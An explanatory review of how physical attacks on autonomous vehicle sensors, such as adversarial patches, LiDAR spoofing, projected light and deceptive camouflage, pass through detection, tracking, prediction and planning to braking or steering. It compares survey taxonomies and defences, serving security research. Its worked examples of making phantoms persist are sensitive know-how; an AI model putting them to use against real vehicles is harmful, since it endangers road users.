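# How attacks on cameras and LiDAR reach the controls of autonomous vehicles and robots

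## What lies between a sensor and a control command?

An autonomous vehicle is a car, ground robot or drone that senses its surroundings and moves without a human at the controls. Many rely on cameras and on LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Since the late 2010s, security researchers have shown that an outsider can disturb both, for instance with a printed pattern that misleads a neural network that interprets images, or with laser light that a LiDAR records as an object. Whether this causes harm depends on the software between the sensor and the steering, brakes or motors. That software has several stages, each of which may discard a false reading, pass it on or amplify it.

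Most vehicles in this research are modular systems, in which separate parts handle perception, localisation, prediction, planning and control. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe this layout for cars, ground robots and drones in *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences. (SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey paper in computer security, and several works share the title.) The alternative is an end-to-end system, in which a jointly trained network maps sensor data to a path or to control commands.

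Each part of a modular system treats the output of the part before it as correct. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, say this assumption is what makes perception errors dangerous, since a wrong detection can lead to a wrong plan and then to a wrong braking command. A link is a step where an error passes from one part to the next, such as from detection to tracking. The propagation path is the chain of links from the disturbed sensor to the physical consequence. Zhang and colleagues draw this path as a graph.

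### From measurement to detected objects

Autoware, an open-source driving system for road vehicles, is a convenient example because its developers publicly document the messages that pass between its parts. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* covers version 2.0.0. In this design, a frame, or one round of sensor measurements, starts as camera images and a point cloud, the set of 3D points measured by the LiDAR.

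An image is a grid of colour values. A neural network searches it and returns a list of detections. Khan and colleagues write each detection as a triple (*b*, class, *s*), where *b* is a rectangle in pixel coordinates, class is a label such as "pedestrian", and *s* is a confidence score. Images show the lettering on a sign, the colour of a traffic light and the difference between a cyclist and a post, but they lose much of this in poor light.

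A single image doesn't measure distance directly. In the simplest camera model, an object of width *W* at distance *Z* covers *w* = *fW*/*Z* pixels, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. A small object nearby and a large one far away can therefore fill the same rectangle. Software can estimate the distance if it assumes a typical width for the object. With *f* = 1,000 and an assumed car width of 1.8 metres, it estimates that a car covering 40 pixels is 45 metres away. If a disturbance shrinks the rectangle to 36 pixels, the estimate rises to 50 metres. Stereo cameras and depth-estimating networks use other methods, but they also infer distance from images.

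LiDAR measures distance directly. A pulse that returns after time *t* has travelled to the object and back, so the distance is *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A delay of 200 nanoseconds means the object is 30 metres away. The resulting point cloud has coordinates in metres. LiDAR also works at night because it supplies its own light. But a point cloud has no colour and records little else about appearance. It also gets sparser with distance. Two beams 0.2 degrees apart strike a surface 50 metres away about 17 centimetres from each other, so a distant pedestrian may appear as only a handful of points.

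A LiDAR detector turns these points into 3D boxes, each with a position and size in metres and a heading. Autoware's default network, CenterPoint, sorts the points into cells 0.32 metres wide and covers a square that reaches 76.8 metres from the vehicle in each direction. It keeps only boxes with a score of at least 0.35, so an attacker can make an object disappear from the detector's output by lowering its score from 0.6 to 0.3, for example, without erasing its points.

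### Fusion, tracking and prediction

Sensor fusion combines the sensors into one estimate. Khan and colleagues distinguish two main designs. Early fusion merges raw or lightly processed data, for example by projecting the LiDAR points onto the camera image, and lets one network learn from both. Late fusion runs a detector for each sensor and matches the results. It projects the LiDAR's 3D box *b*<sub>L</sub> into the image and pairs it with the camera's box *b*<sub>C</sub> if

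IoU(Proj(*b*<sub>L</sub>), *b*<sub>C</sub>) > τ.

IoU (intersection over union) is the area the two rectangles share divided by the total area they cover, and τ is a threshold the designers choose.

Not every vehicle fuses cameras and LiDAR at this point. In Autoware's default configuration, LiDAR detectors alone find vehicles and pedestrians, while the cameras read the traffic lights. A pattern on the back of a van would therefore have no camera-based vehicle detector to mislead, but interference with the image of a traffic light could still have an effect. Whether an attack has a path to the controls can thus depend on the vehicle's configuration.

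Tracking joins detections from successive moments into one history per object. When new detections arrive, Autoware's tracker predicts each existing track's state at the time of the measurement, matches detections to tracks, and updates the matched tracks. It deletes tracks that have gone too long without a match and starts new ones for unmatched detections. Tracking gives each object an identity number and a velocity, which a single 3D box does not have. By default, the tracker publishes its results ten times a second, so a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour moves about 1.4 metres between outputs.

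Prediction then forecasts where the tracked objects will go over the next few seconds. Autoware's standard method uses the lanes on a detailed map and assumes that a car in a turning lane will probably turn. According to Autoware's *Perception*, the planner receives each object's class, the probability that it exists, its position, velocity, acceleration and shape, and one or more forecast paths. Each path is a series of future positions at fixed time intervals, with a confidence value.

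Autoware has a second channel that bypasses all of this. It sends the planner every LiDAR point classified as an obstacle rather than ground, without any shape or velocity attached. This is a safety measure, because an obstacle such as a fallen branch may not match any class the detector knows. However, an attacker's false points could in principle reach the planner this way even if no detector reports a phantom object (one that is not there).

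### Localisation, planning and control

Localisation estimates the vehicle's own position and heading, often to within centimetres. Satellite navigation supplies an absolute position, and an inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures acceleration and rotation between satellite fixes. A Kalman filter, an algorithm that weights each source by its expected error, commonly combines them. Self-driving cars also compare camera or LiDAR data with a high-definition map. Most of the chain between sensor and control command relies on localisation. In Autoware, for example, perception, planning and control all use the estimated position. A disturbed point cloud can therefore corrupt the list of objects or shift the vehicle's estimated position.

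According to Autoware's *Planning*, the planner receives the vehicle's position, speed and acceleration, the predicted objects, the obstacle points, the traffic signals and the map. It plans in increasing detail. The route is a list of lanes to the destination, the path is a rough line along those lanes with speed limits, and the trajectory is a sequence of precise positions, speeds and accelerations. A validator checks the trajectory before the controller receives it. The trajectory contains no pixels or laser points, so a phantom object appears in it only as a lower speed or a bend in the line.

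Control converts the trajectory into commands. Autoware's *Control component design* divides this work between a lateral and a longitudinal controller. The lateral controller sets the angle of the tyres and how fast that angle should change. By default, it does this by simulating a short stretch of future motion and picking the best steering. The longitudinal controller sets a target velocity, an acceleration and a jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). An adapter then looks up which accelerator or brake pedal value produces that acceleration in the particular vehicle. Before the commands leave the software, a gate limits abnormal values such as a sudden steering change. This restricts how violent a manoeuvre can be, but the gate treats a moderate braking command the same way whether or not the obstacle exists.

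### Cars, ground robots and drones

In the layouts that Zhang and colleagues describe, cars have more stages between detection and planning than ground robots and drones do. Self-driving cars track other road users and predict their motion because they must follow and merge with traffic. Ground robots and drones more often work in unstructured places without lanes. They typically plan a path from their current position to a known goal and adjust it when an obstacle appears. They often estimate their position from wheel sensors, an IMU and the apparent motion of the surroundings in camera or LiDAR data. An error in a robot's obstacle map may therefore pass through fewer stages before it reaches the planner than the same error in a car.

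Control rates also differ. Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation system for ground robots, computes a new motion command 20 times a second (20 Hz) by default, using a map of nearby obstacles, according to Nav2's *Controller Server*. A multirotor drone needs faster control to stay in the air. Zhang and colleagues give 400 Hz for low-level control in PX4, an open-source autopilot, and 100–250 Hz for the higher-level controllers that keep a drone on its trajectory. *Copter Attitude Control* also gives 400 Hz for ArduPilot, another autopilot, when it runs on Pixhawk flight computers.

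PX4's *Controller Diagrams* show how these controllers are nested. The outermost compares the desired position with the estimated one and sets a target velocity. The next turns the velocity error into an acceleration, which the software converts into a total thrust and a tilt. An attitude controller converts the tilt into a target rotation rate, and the innermost loop adjusts the motors until the gyroscope measures that rate. Each cycle of this last loop takes 2.5 milliseconds, which is too short to wait for a camera image. A disturbed image normally affects the outer loops, through the estimates of position and velocity.

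### How attackers interfere

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often only slightly, so that a trained network gives a wrong answer. The attacker works out which changes move the network's output most and combines many small ones that push it the same way. An attacker in a laboratory can edit the pixels of a stored image, but one on a road has no access to the pixels and must change the scene or the signal.

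An adversarial patch alters the scene itself, with a printed or projected pattern on a sign, a vehicle or the road surface. The pattern usually stays fixed, but the view of it changes as the car moves. Designers therefore optimise a patch over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions, a technique called expectation over transformation. Zhang and colleagues still consider it hard to keep the effect precise and continuous when both the vehicle and the target object are moving.

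Spoofing means sending a sensor false signals that it registers as real measurements. LiDAR spoofing uses laser pulses timed to resemble reflections, and it can add points where nothing stands or mask the returns from a real object. Satellite receivers and radar can also be spoofed. A physical adversarial object, such as a 3D-printed shape or an ordinary board in an unusual place, needs no transmitter. The sensor measures the object correctly, but the network then misinterprets the measurement, so checks on the sensor's signal will not catch the error.

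How much an attacker must know varies widely. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, use three levels:

- **White-box:** the attacker knows the whole system, including the design of the target network and the relevant sensor parameters.
- **Grey-box:** some of this is missing, typically the network's internal weights, though the attacker may still see its confidence scores or know details of the sensor.
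- **Black-box:** the attacker has no access to anything inside the vehicle. One option is to design the attack on a substitute network and hope that it transfers.

Shen and colleagues reviewed attacks that were nearly all from 2017 to 2021. Of these, 66.7% assumed white-box knowledge and only 9.3% were black-box. Zhang and colleagues, whose review covers work up to 2025, still report that many studies assume white-box access and that black-box variants are usually weaker. A high success rate under white-box conditions is therefore closer to an upper bound than to an estimate of what a roadside attacker without inside knowledge of the system could achieve.

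### Component-level success and system-level effect

Success rates also depend on where researchers measure them. An attack succeeds at the component level when the attacked part gives the wrong output, such as when a detector misses a pedestrian. It has a system-level effect when the vehicle itself behaves wrongly, for example by colliding, braking without cause or leaving its lane. Shen and colleagues require a closed-loop evaluation of the full driving system to establish a system-level effect. In a closed loop, the vehicle's reactions change what its sensors record next.

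Suppose that a patch on the car ahead makes a camera detector miss the car in two consecutive frames. At the detector level, the attack has succeeded in both. But the tracker already has a history for that car, so it carries the track forward from the last known position and speed. The planner continues to receive an object in the lane, and the vehicle keeps its distance. If the misses last until the tracker deletes the track, and no other sensor reports the car, the planner no longer receives an object to brake for.

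## How do surveys classify the spread of an attack?

A patch that hides the car ahead from a camera detector may cause a collision or have no effect on the vehicle. Researchers who survey these attacks need to record which of these happened and where the error stopped. Shen and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues each have a scheme for this, and Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues added another in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The schemes differ mainly in how much of the error's path they cover.

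| Survey | Papers (years searched) | Vehicles | What the survey records for each attack | Where the recorded path ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 53 (2017–2021) | Road vehicles | Attacked component, method, attacker's knowledge and goal | Intended effect on the vehicle |
| Khan and colleagues | 48 (2019–2025) | Road vehicles | Sensor, module, class of attack and objective | Error in perception |
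| Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues | 21 (January 2017–January 2024) | Cars and drones | Circumstances of the attack, the network's error and the vehicle's failure | Observed failure of the vehicle |
| Zhang and colleagues | 121 (2015–2025) | Cars, ground robots and drones | Each error on the path and the conditions for passing it on | Physical consequence |

### Two gaps between an attack and its effect

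Shen and colleagues start from two gaps that an attack must cross. One is the system-to-AI gap, between what an attacker can do on a road, such as attaching a sticker or firing a laser, and the change in pixels or points that would mislead the network. Researchers may know which change would work but find no physical action that produces it.

The AI-to-system gap is the difference between an attack succeeding against an AI component and affecting the whole system. For example, an attack may cause the component to miss an object that is too far away to matter for emergency braking.

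The system-to-AI gap looked like a strong barrier until 2018, when two papers demonstrated physical attacks on camera detectors. A 2017 paper had concluded that adversarial examples were not a concern for object detection in autonomous vehicles.

Shen and colleagues searched the leading conferences in security, computer vision, machine learning, AI and robotics, and added a few well-known papers from elsewhere. They left out work that altered stored images without showing that the change was feasible on a road, and attacks on algorithms that driving systems don't use, such as general image classifiers. Of the remaining 53 papers, 48 presented new attacks and eight presented new defences, so a few did both.

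These exclusion rules require papers to address only the system-to-AI gap. Many of the included papers never measured what the vehicle did. Shen and colleagues call this lack of system-level evaluation the field's most critical methodological problem, and they built a shared simulation platform, PASS, to address it.

One survey classifies attacks by target, goal, method and the attacker's knowledge. Some attacks aim to corrupt a component's output, and the survey describes these goals by their effect on the vehicle. The vehicle may face a safety hazard, break a traffic rule or get stuck, for instance because it keeps detecting a red light. Other attacks aim to extract private information, such as the vehicle's location, or to delay or stop a component's output.

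In this scheme, the patch on the car ahead is a physical attack on camera object detection, meant to create a safety hazard. This classification describes where the attack starts and what the attacker wants. It would be the same even if the tracker had kept following the car through every frame in which the detector missed it.

### Sensor, module, class and objective

Khan and colleagues arrange attacks in four layers. They began with 124 candidate papers and kept 48 peer-reviewed ones. They excluded drones and other robots, whose sensors and surroundings often differ from those of cars.

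The first layer is the sensor, and the second is the module that processes its data, such as traffic sign recognition, lane detection or depth estimation. The third is the class of attack, and there are six classes: signal spoofing, adversarial perturbation (which includes patches), physical adversarial objects, physical objects, data poisoning and denial of service. A physical adversarial object is a shape designed to mislead a network, while a physical object is an ordinary item, such as a cardboard sheet, in a place where it causes an error. Data poisoning plants misleading examples in a network's training data. Denial of service is an overload that blinds a sensor or slows the processing.

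The last layer is the attacker's objective. An attack may hide an object, create a phantom object, or change an object's label to a chosen wrong one or to any wrong one. It may also move the tracker's box away from the object's true position.

Khan and colleagues divide the six classes into 20 attack methods. They count two methods as different if the medium, the target module or the physical principle differs. A sticker on a traffic sign and an image projected onto the sign both mislead sign recognition, but they are separate methods because one is a physical object and the other is light. One paper can contribute to several methods.

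Khan and colleagues draw their classification as a flow diagram in which a band's width shows how many studies followed that route. The LiDAR band leads to failures of detection and tracking, and from there to hidden and phantom objects. No study in the collection links satellite spoofing to errors in semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel or point, but Khan and colleagues point out that such a gap doesn't mean the attack is impossible. The wide bands, which they describe as a concentration of risk, show only where research has been concentrated, and a heavily studied route is not necessarily more dangerous than one that few researchers have tried.

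The patch on the car ahead would run from the camera to object detection, then to adversarial perturbation, and end at a hidden object. Trajectory prediction is among the target modules, but the objectives are still errors of perception and do not include braking, leaving the lane or colliding.

### Attacks that end in a vehicle failure

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues instead start from the end of the path, including a paper only if its authors reported that the vehicle itself failed, in simulation or in reality. Their search returned 9,748 papers. Filtering by journal and conference left 1,125, reading the titles left 83, and reading the abstracts left 30. Following citations in both directions raised the number to 50, and 21 remained after a full reading. An earlier version with the same title (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) covered 19 papers. Both searches ended in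 January 2024, so the taxonomy is less recent than its publication date suggests.

They also exclude attacks that disturb a sensor without targeting a deep-learning model. This rules out a 2023 laser attack that removes objects from LiDAR data, which Zhang and colleagues include. They exclude papers that tested an attack only on recorded data, too.

The taxonomy has 12 categories, which cover four matters:

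- **The setting:** the type of vehicle, the deep-learning model, the driving system, and the scenario in which the attack works.
- **The attacker:** the thing the attacker alters (such as a billboard or the input image), the capability this requires, the attacker's knowledge, and the attack type. The type is either poisoning, which tampers with training data, or evasion, which misleads a finished model.
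- **The aim:** whether the attack and the network's error are specific or general, and whether the attacker seeks a particular vehicle failure.
- **The outcome:** the result for the model and the result for the vehicle.

The outcome categories link errors in the driving system to the vehicle's resulting behavior. In the collected papers, a wrong steering angle mostly makes the vehicle leave its path. Missed and phantom objects often lead to crashes or unexpected changes of speed, while misclassifications and wrong decisions can make a car ignore signals or hit another vehicle.

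Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also distinguish between targeted and untargeted chains of consequences. In a targeted chain, the attacker causes a specific error to produce a specific failure. For example, lines painted on a bend may reverse the predicted steering angle so that the car leaves its lane. In an untargeted chain, the attacker causes any error and observes what the vehicle does, such as by adding false boxes to a detector's output and waiting for the car to misbehave.

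Targeted chains are more effective but require deeper knowledge of the system. The survey says researchers therefore often settle for untargeted chains, but it lists 14 papers under targeted chains and only five under untargeted ones. One paper appears in both lists and three appear in neither, so the distinction is more useful for describing individual attacks than for counting them.

At least two assessors classified each paper. Of the 228 entries in their shared table, about 9% led to major disagreements over the right category and about 35% to minor ones over wording. The assessors resolved these in weekly meetings. Classifying the attacker's knowledge caused the most trouble at first, partly because papers don't always state it.

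No category covers what happens between the network's error and the vehicle's failure. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues note that researchers have rarely studied why some attacks on a model never reach the vehicle. Their own collection of papers is poorly suited to answering this because they excluded papers that reported no vehicle failure.

### The System Error Propagation Graph

Zhang and colleagues describe the missing middle with a System Error Propagation Graph. Formally, it is a directed hypergraph

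*G* = (*V*, *T*),

where *V* is a set of nodes and *T* a set of transitions, or arrows, between them. In an ordinary graph, each arrow joins one node to one other. In a hypergraph, an arrow can start from several nodes at once. This is useful for an object that must escape both the camera and the LiDAR, because two errors together then produce one missed object.

Each node is a triple:

*v* = (ID, Type, Attributes).

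Each node in the survey's graph is an attack, an error or an impact. An attack node is the point where the attacker enters, such as a patch or a spoofed signal. An error node is a wrong state inside the system, such as a phantom object or a false position. An impact node is a physical consequence, such as a collision. The survey lists 12 attack nodes, 41 error nodes and 13 impact nodes. Only two of the errors belong to planning and none to control, so the graph covers the stages near the sensors in much more detail than planning and control.

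Each transition is a pair:

*t* = (ID, Condition).

Each transition is an arrow from an attack to an error, from one error to another, or from an error to an impact. Its condition specifies when an error can pass along the arrow. The condition is either a true-or-false expression about the attributes of the connected nodes or a note in plain language, such as "camera dominates sensor fusion". A propagation path is open if every condition along it holds.

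For patches that hide an object, the survey's path runs as follows:

image patch → object missing from the camera's detections → object missing from the system's list → planning error → collision.

The step from the camera's detections to the system's list has the condition "camera-only", so the path can end there in a vehicle that also detects objects with LiDAR. The other three schemes have no standard way to record such a condition.

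Six attributes describe a node:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Precision | Low: the attacker doesn't control the error. Medium: the attacker aims for a particular error, with considerable uncertainty. High: the attacker controls the error exactly and reliably. |
| Continuity | Low: the error lasts a single frame. Medium: it affects several frames, but not consistently. High: it occurs reliably in every frame. |
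| Intensity | Low: the error is invisible or looks like a normal fault. Medium: it is noticeable but has limited impact. High: it clearly exceeds normal faults. |
| DynamicTarget | True if the attacked vehicle is moving. |
| DynamicImpact | True if the value of the error changes over time, as with a phantom car that moves. |
| DistanceImpactToTarget | Close: the vehicle must respond at once. Medium: the error will affect it soon. Far: the error has no direct influence on it. |

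DynamicImpact and Continuity are easy to confuse. A phantom that stands still for ten seconds has high Continuity but no DynamicImpact.

Zhang and colleagues draw a graph for each paper by hand. To keep the graphs consistent, they follow a set of rules, nine of which appear in the main text:

| Rule | Content |
|---|---|
| R1 | An error inherits the attributes of the error that caused it, unless another rule changes them. |
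| R2 | If real-world factors outside the attacker's control reduce accuracy, Precision is Medium at most. |
| R3 | If the attack succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames, Continuity is Medium at most. |
| R4 | Tracking can raise Continuity from Medium to High. |
| R5 | Prediction can shorten the distance from Medium to Close. |
| R6 | An error passes into tracking only with at least Medium Continuity, and into prediction only with High Continuity. Both steps require DynamicImpact. |
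| R7 | Sensor fusion is a transition that merges the errors of several sensors. The attack continues only if its error dominates the result. |
| R8 | A transition to a planning error is scenario-dependent if it requires a certain object geometry or a certain motion or intention of the vehicle. |
| R9 | A collision or braking requires a Close distance and a moving vehicle. |

The survey prints the thresholds in R6 inconsistently, but only "at least" works, since no value ranks above High. The appendix expands the list to 27 rules. Under one of the added rules, the analyst removes a transition or marks it "only if recovery fails" if a later part of the system would probably correct the error. Under another, the analyst notes how strong the evidence for a transition is, for example whether it comes from a full system or only from simulation.

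In R4, the tracker's persistence can help an attacker, although it protected the vehicle in the patch example. If a phantom appears in most but not all frames, the tracker can fill the gaps and pass on an object that seems to be there continuously.

### A spoofed lead vehicle

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the rules with an attacker who spoofs LiDAR to create a phantom car and make the vehicle behind it brake. They find two paths from the laser to the brakes.

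On the direct path, spoofed points create a phantom in the LiDAR detections, fusion adds the phantom to the system's list of objects, and the vehicle brakes hard. The path usually fails at R9, which requires the phantom to be close. Nearby objects normally return dense point clouds, but an attacker can spoof only a limited number of points within a narrow angle, and newer LiDARs have countermeasures. According to the survey, phantoms less than 5 metres away are difficult to create against modern sensors and robust detectors.

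The longer path passes through tracking and prediction. Suppose that the attacker creates a phantom car at medium distance, that it moves, and that the spoofing works in 80% of frames. The rules then apply in this order:

1. R3 limits Continuity to Medium, because 80% is below the 90% threshold.
2. R7 lets the phantom through fusion only if the LiDAR's error dominates. If the camera overrules it, both paths end here.
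3. R6 allows the error into tracking, since Continuity is Medium and the phantom moves.
4. R4 raises Continuity to High, because the tracker can bridge the missing frames.
5. R6 now allows the error into prediction.
6. R5 shortens the distance from Medium to Close, because the forecast brings the phantom into the vehicle's way.
7. R9 permits braking, provided that the vehicle is moving.

An attacker can exploit a planner's forecast instead of placing laser points close to the vehicle. If the vehicle travels at 15 metres per second and the phantom appears 25 metres ahead, moving in the same direction at 10 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 5 metres every second. At constant speeds, it will be 5 metres after four seconds. A planner that looks this far ahead has a reason to brake, even though the attacker never had to place a point within 5 metres of the sensor. Whether it brakes hard or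 gently depends on the planner and the scene.

Zhang and colleagues infer from earlier work that existing spoofing techniques can meet the requirements of this longer path, but they did not test the path on a vehicle. The rules also have a weakness, because none of the nine sets a minimum for Precision. Elsewhere in the survey, the researchers write that attacks through tracking and prediction need high precision and continuity at the detection stage. An analyst who applied only the rules could therefore mark a path as open even though the phantom moved too erratically for a tracker to follow.

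Researchers can also use the graphs to look for new attacks. Zhang and colleagues searched for open or weakly constrained paths that no published attack had used. They proposed 12 new attacks and tried three of them on recorded driving data.

### Defences as changes to the graph

Zhang and colleagues also use the graph to sort defences, placing each type at the node or transition it affects rather than grouping defences only by technique. They list seven types, counting fusion in perception and fusion in localisation separately.

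| Defence | Where it acts |
|---|---|
| Sensor hardware and checks on raw signals, such as random timing of LiDAR pulses | On the attack node, by limiting what an attacker can inject |
| Sensor fusion in perception | On the transition from one sensor's detection error to an error in the combined detections |
| Sensor fusion in localisation | On the transition from one sensor's position error to an error in the combined position |
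| More robust AI models | On the errors in the networks' outputs |
| Checks for consistency over time, in space or with the context | On detection and tracking errors that lack Precision or Continuity |
| Monitoring and recovery in the control software | On the planning error, before it reaches the motors or brakes |
| Comparison with data from other vehicles | On the corresponding error, such as a false position or a phantom object |

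This arrangement shows which paths a defence leaves open. In the lead-vehicle example, random pulse timing could interrupt both paths, because both start with the laser. A method that only made close phantoms harder to create would leave the path through tracking open, and a check for implausible tracks would not stop a close phantom from causing braking directly.

Each position also has a typical weakness. Attackers may overcome protected hardware with stronger spoofers, and they can adapt their attacks to a particular fusion method. Consistency checks rely on flaws in the attack, so they become less effective as attacks become more precise and continuous. Control software can respond to many kinds of attack because it doesn't have to identify the cause of an error, but it works best against large or lasting deviations and may miss subtle ones. Comparison with other vehicles requires good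 communication and a reason to trust their data.

### How far to trust the graphs

Two experts independently drew a graph for each attack, then compared their versions and agreed on one. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the experts disagreed, so it is unclear how much the result depends on who applies the rules.

They then asked 15 researchers in autonomous vehicle security to review the graphs. Each assessed the graph of a paper that they had written or knew well, and 87% were confident or very confident in their assessment. The reviews covered 13 categories of attack, out of 34 in the survey's main table. (The text gives the total as 38.)

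At least 14 of the 15 reviewers rated the graph as correct or largely correct on each of six aspects, including the paths, the conditions and the assumptions. All of them found the representation of propagation paths sufficient, and 93% approved of the way the graph handles assumptions and constraints. The treatment of uncertainty had the lowest approval, at 53%, or eight reviewers. About three quarters estimated that an expert could draw a graph for a familiar paper in less than an hour.

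The reviewers compared the graphs with publications, not with crashes or test drives. Their ratings are therefore good evidence that the graphs represent the papers faithfully, but weaker evidence about real vehicles, because a graph can accurately reproduce a paper's mistaken assumptions.

Zhang and colleagues also had language models from 2025 draw graphs from the full text of the papers. Every graph contained a complete chain from attack to impact. By the researchers' own assessment, 65–70% had no structural errors and another 25–30% had one or two. The models repeatedly added a camera–LiDAR fusion step that the paper did not contain. This could make an attack look harder than it was, so the researchers still recommend that an expert check each graph.

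The graph's main limitation, as its low score for uncertainty suggests, is that it is qualitative, with three levels for most attributes and no probabilities. Suppose that an error must cross four links and that each lets it through independently. If the chance at each link is 90%, the error survives the whole path about 66% of the time, compared with about 6% if the chance is 50%. The graph could show both paths as open, although an attack is about ten times as likely to succeed on the first. Zhang and colleagues describe their method as a tool for organising knowledge, not for formal verification, and say it should complement realistic experiments.

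The method also assumes a modular system. The survey excludes end-to-end systems, which may have no separate detection, tracking or prediction errors to draw as nodes. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues include end-to-end systems, and their categories fit these systems easily because the categories require only a wrong model output, such as a steering angle, and a vehicle failure.

### Life cycles, and surveys that stop at perception

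In *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, a survey of 237 papers selected from 1,041 search results, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) instead organise the subject into three tables, which they call matrices. The life-cycle–attack matrix sorts attacks by whether they occur during data collection, training or operation. The exposure–impact matrix links weaknesses in the design of AI models, such as their need for large amounts of data, to attack methods and consequences such as sabotage. The stack–threat matrix assigns threats to perception, planning and control.

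The life cycle includes tampering with training data, or poisoning, which the propagation graph largely leaves out. The attacker may act months before the vehicle drives anywhere. The vehicle then behaves normally until its camera records a particular trigger, such as a sign with a certain mark. None of the graph's 12 attack nodes represents poisoning, although Zhang and colleagues review one such attack on a LiDAR detector. The surveys by Khan and colleagues and by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues both have a category for it.

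The Lancaster survey is less useful for studying individual links, because its three layers are too broad to show whether an error stopped at fusion or at tracking. Only 79 of the 237 papers it reviews deal specifically with autonomous systems, and the other 158 concern computer vision in general. Almost half of all the papers are about defences, which Lopez Pellicer and colleagues score by speed, adaptability, interpretability and use of resources.

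Several other surveys don't follow errors beyond perception. According to Lopez Pellicer and colleagues, a 2024 review by Badjie and colleagues covers attacks on image classification for autonomous driving but not their spread through planning and control. Zhang and colleagues compare seven earlier surveys and list only perception as the attack location in a 2024 survey of camera image processing by Kühr and colleagues. A 2023 survey by Xu and colleagues does trace attacks from module to module, but it doesn't describe properties of the errors, such as their precision or duration, which would help explain why one phantom object makes a car brake and another disappears in the tracker.

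## How does a manipulated camera image lead to a wrong driving action?

A manipulated camera image can affect the controls in several ways. Zhang and colleagues trace 12 types of camera attack through a driving system, and the table groups the main ones by the error they cause.

| Camera error | Main conditions at the next stages | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The object is close, the misses continue from frame to frame, and no other sensor reports it | Collision |
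| Phantom object | The phantom is close and persistent, and no other sensor overrules the camera | Braking |
| Misread sign or traffic light | The error persists, no map data correct it, and the sign matters in that situation | Broken traffic rule |
| False lane line | The error persists from frame to frame | Leaving the lane or road |
| Wrong depth | The error is large and lasts for several frames | Collision or braking |
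| Slow processing | The camera dominates sensor fusion, and the scene leaves little time to react | Collision |

Patterns and strong light can also mislead vehicles that estimate their own position from images.

### One pattern for many views

Chi, Msahli and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, credit expectation over transformation, the usual way to prepare a fixed patch for changing views, to Athalye and colleagues. Designers minimise the average loss of a pattern *δ* over those views:

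min<sub>*δ*</sub> E<sub>*t*∼*T*</sub>[ℓ(*t*(*δ*))].

Here *t* is one set of viewing conditions, such as a distance, an angle and a brightness, and *T* is the range of conditions the attacker expects. *t*(*δ*) is the image of the pattern under those viewing conditions. The loss ℓ falls as the network's output approaches the one the attacker wants. In each round, the software samples random conditions, renders the pattern under them, and adjusts the pattern to lower the average loss.

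Because the method maximises average success, the resulting pattern is a compromise between distances. Suppose one pattern always works at 10 metres and never at 30, while another works in 70% of frames at both. The method selects the second. But if the frames are independent, that pattern has only a 3% chance of working in ten consecutive frames (0.7<sup>10</sup>), so a high average doesn't guarantee the unbroken run of successes that later stages may require.

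Optimisation also can't restore detail that the camera doesn't record. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a patch one metre wide spans 100 pixels at 10 metres but only 20 at 50 metres. Chi and colleagues list other reasons a patch can fail, including colours lost in printing, inaccurate placement, and changes in light and background.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that precision often degrades because of the environment and the attacker's limited knowledge of the system. For example, the camouflage in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) succeeded less often in physical tests than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes didn't match the real ones. Applied to a 1:18 model car, it succeeded in 66–73% of physical tests, depending on the type of network.

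Some attackers can avoid the mismatch by testing patterns in the real setting. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) projected light patterns onto an object and used the camera's images to improve them. Parts of the object disappeared from the estimated depth map. This method accounts for the real projector and surroundings, but the attacker needs access to a comparable scene beforehand.

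### Missed, phantom and displaced objects

An attack can have a high success rate against a detector without causing misses that last long enough for the tracker to drop the object. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier study in which attacks with misdetection rates above 70% could still fail to change how a complete system drove.

Phantoms have a similar problem, and Zhang and colleagues rate the continuity of the patch-based phantoms they reviewed as low. A newer attack, AdvRoad, uses a poster that resembles the road surface to create phantoms in camera-based 3D detectors. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) reports that the poster worked best at 9 to 10 metres. Closer than that, the camera may not capture the whole poster, and farther away the poster covers too little of the image. A car at 50 kilometres per hour crosses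 this one-metre band in 0.07 seconds, so the poster must also work at other distances to produce a lasting phantom.

An attacker can also leave the object visible and shift its apparent position. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a fixed camouflage for a vehicle so that each new viewing angle from a passing car moved the vehicle's detected 3D box a little further towards that car's path. Tracking and prediction then treated the shifts as a vehicle cutting in.

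Ju and colleagues tested this on 220 scenarios from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, with three camera-based 3D detectors and two sets of software for tracking, prediction and planning. They optimised the camouflage over three successive frames. In the best case for the attacker, 87.5% of attacks made the planner brake hard. The attack was stronger in bright light, at close range, at low relative speed and with a larger change of angle.

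This test is more informative than a test of the detector alone because it includes planning. However, the researchers rendered the camouflage onto recorded images, so the test was not closed-loop. They also assumed a camera-only vehicle and, in the main setting, an attacker with full knowledge of its detector.

### Signs and traffic lights

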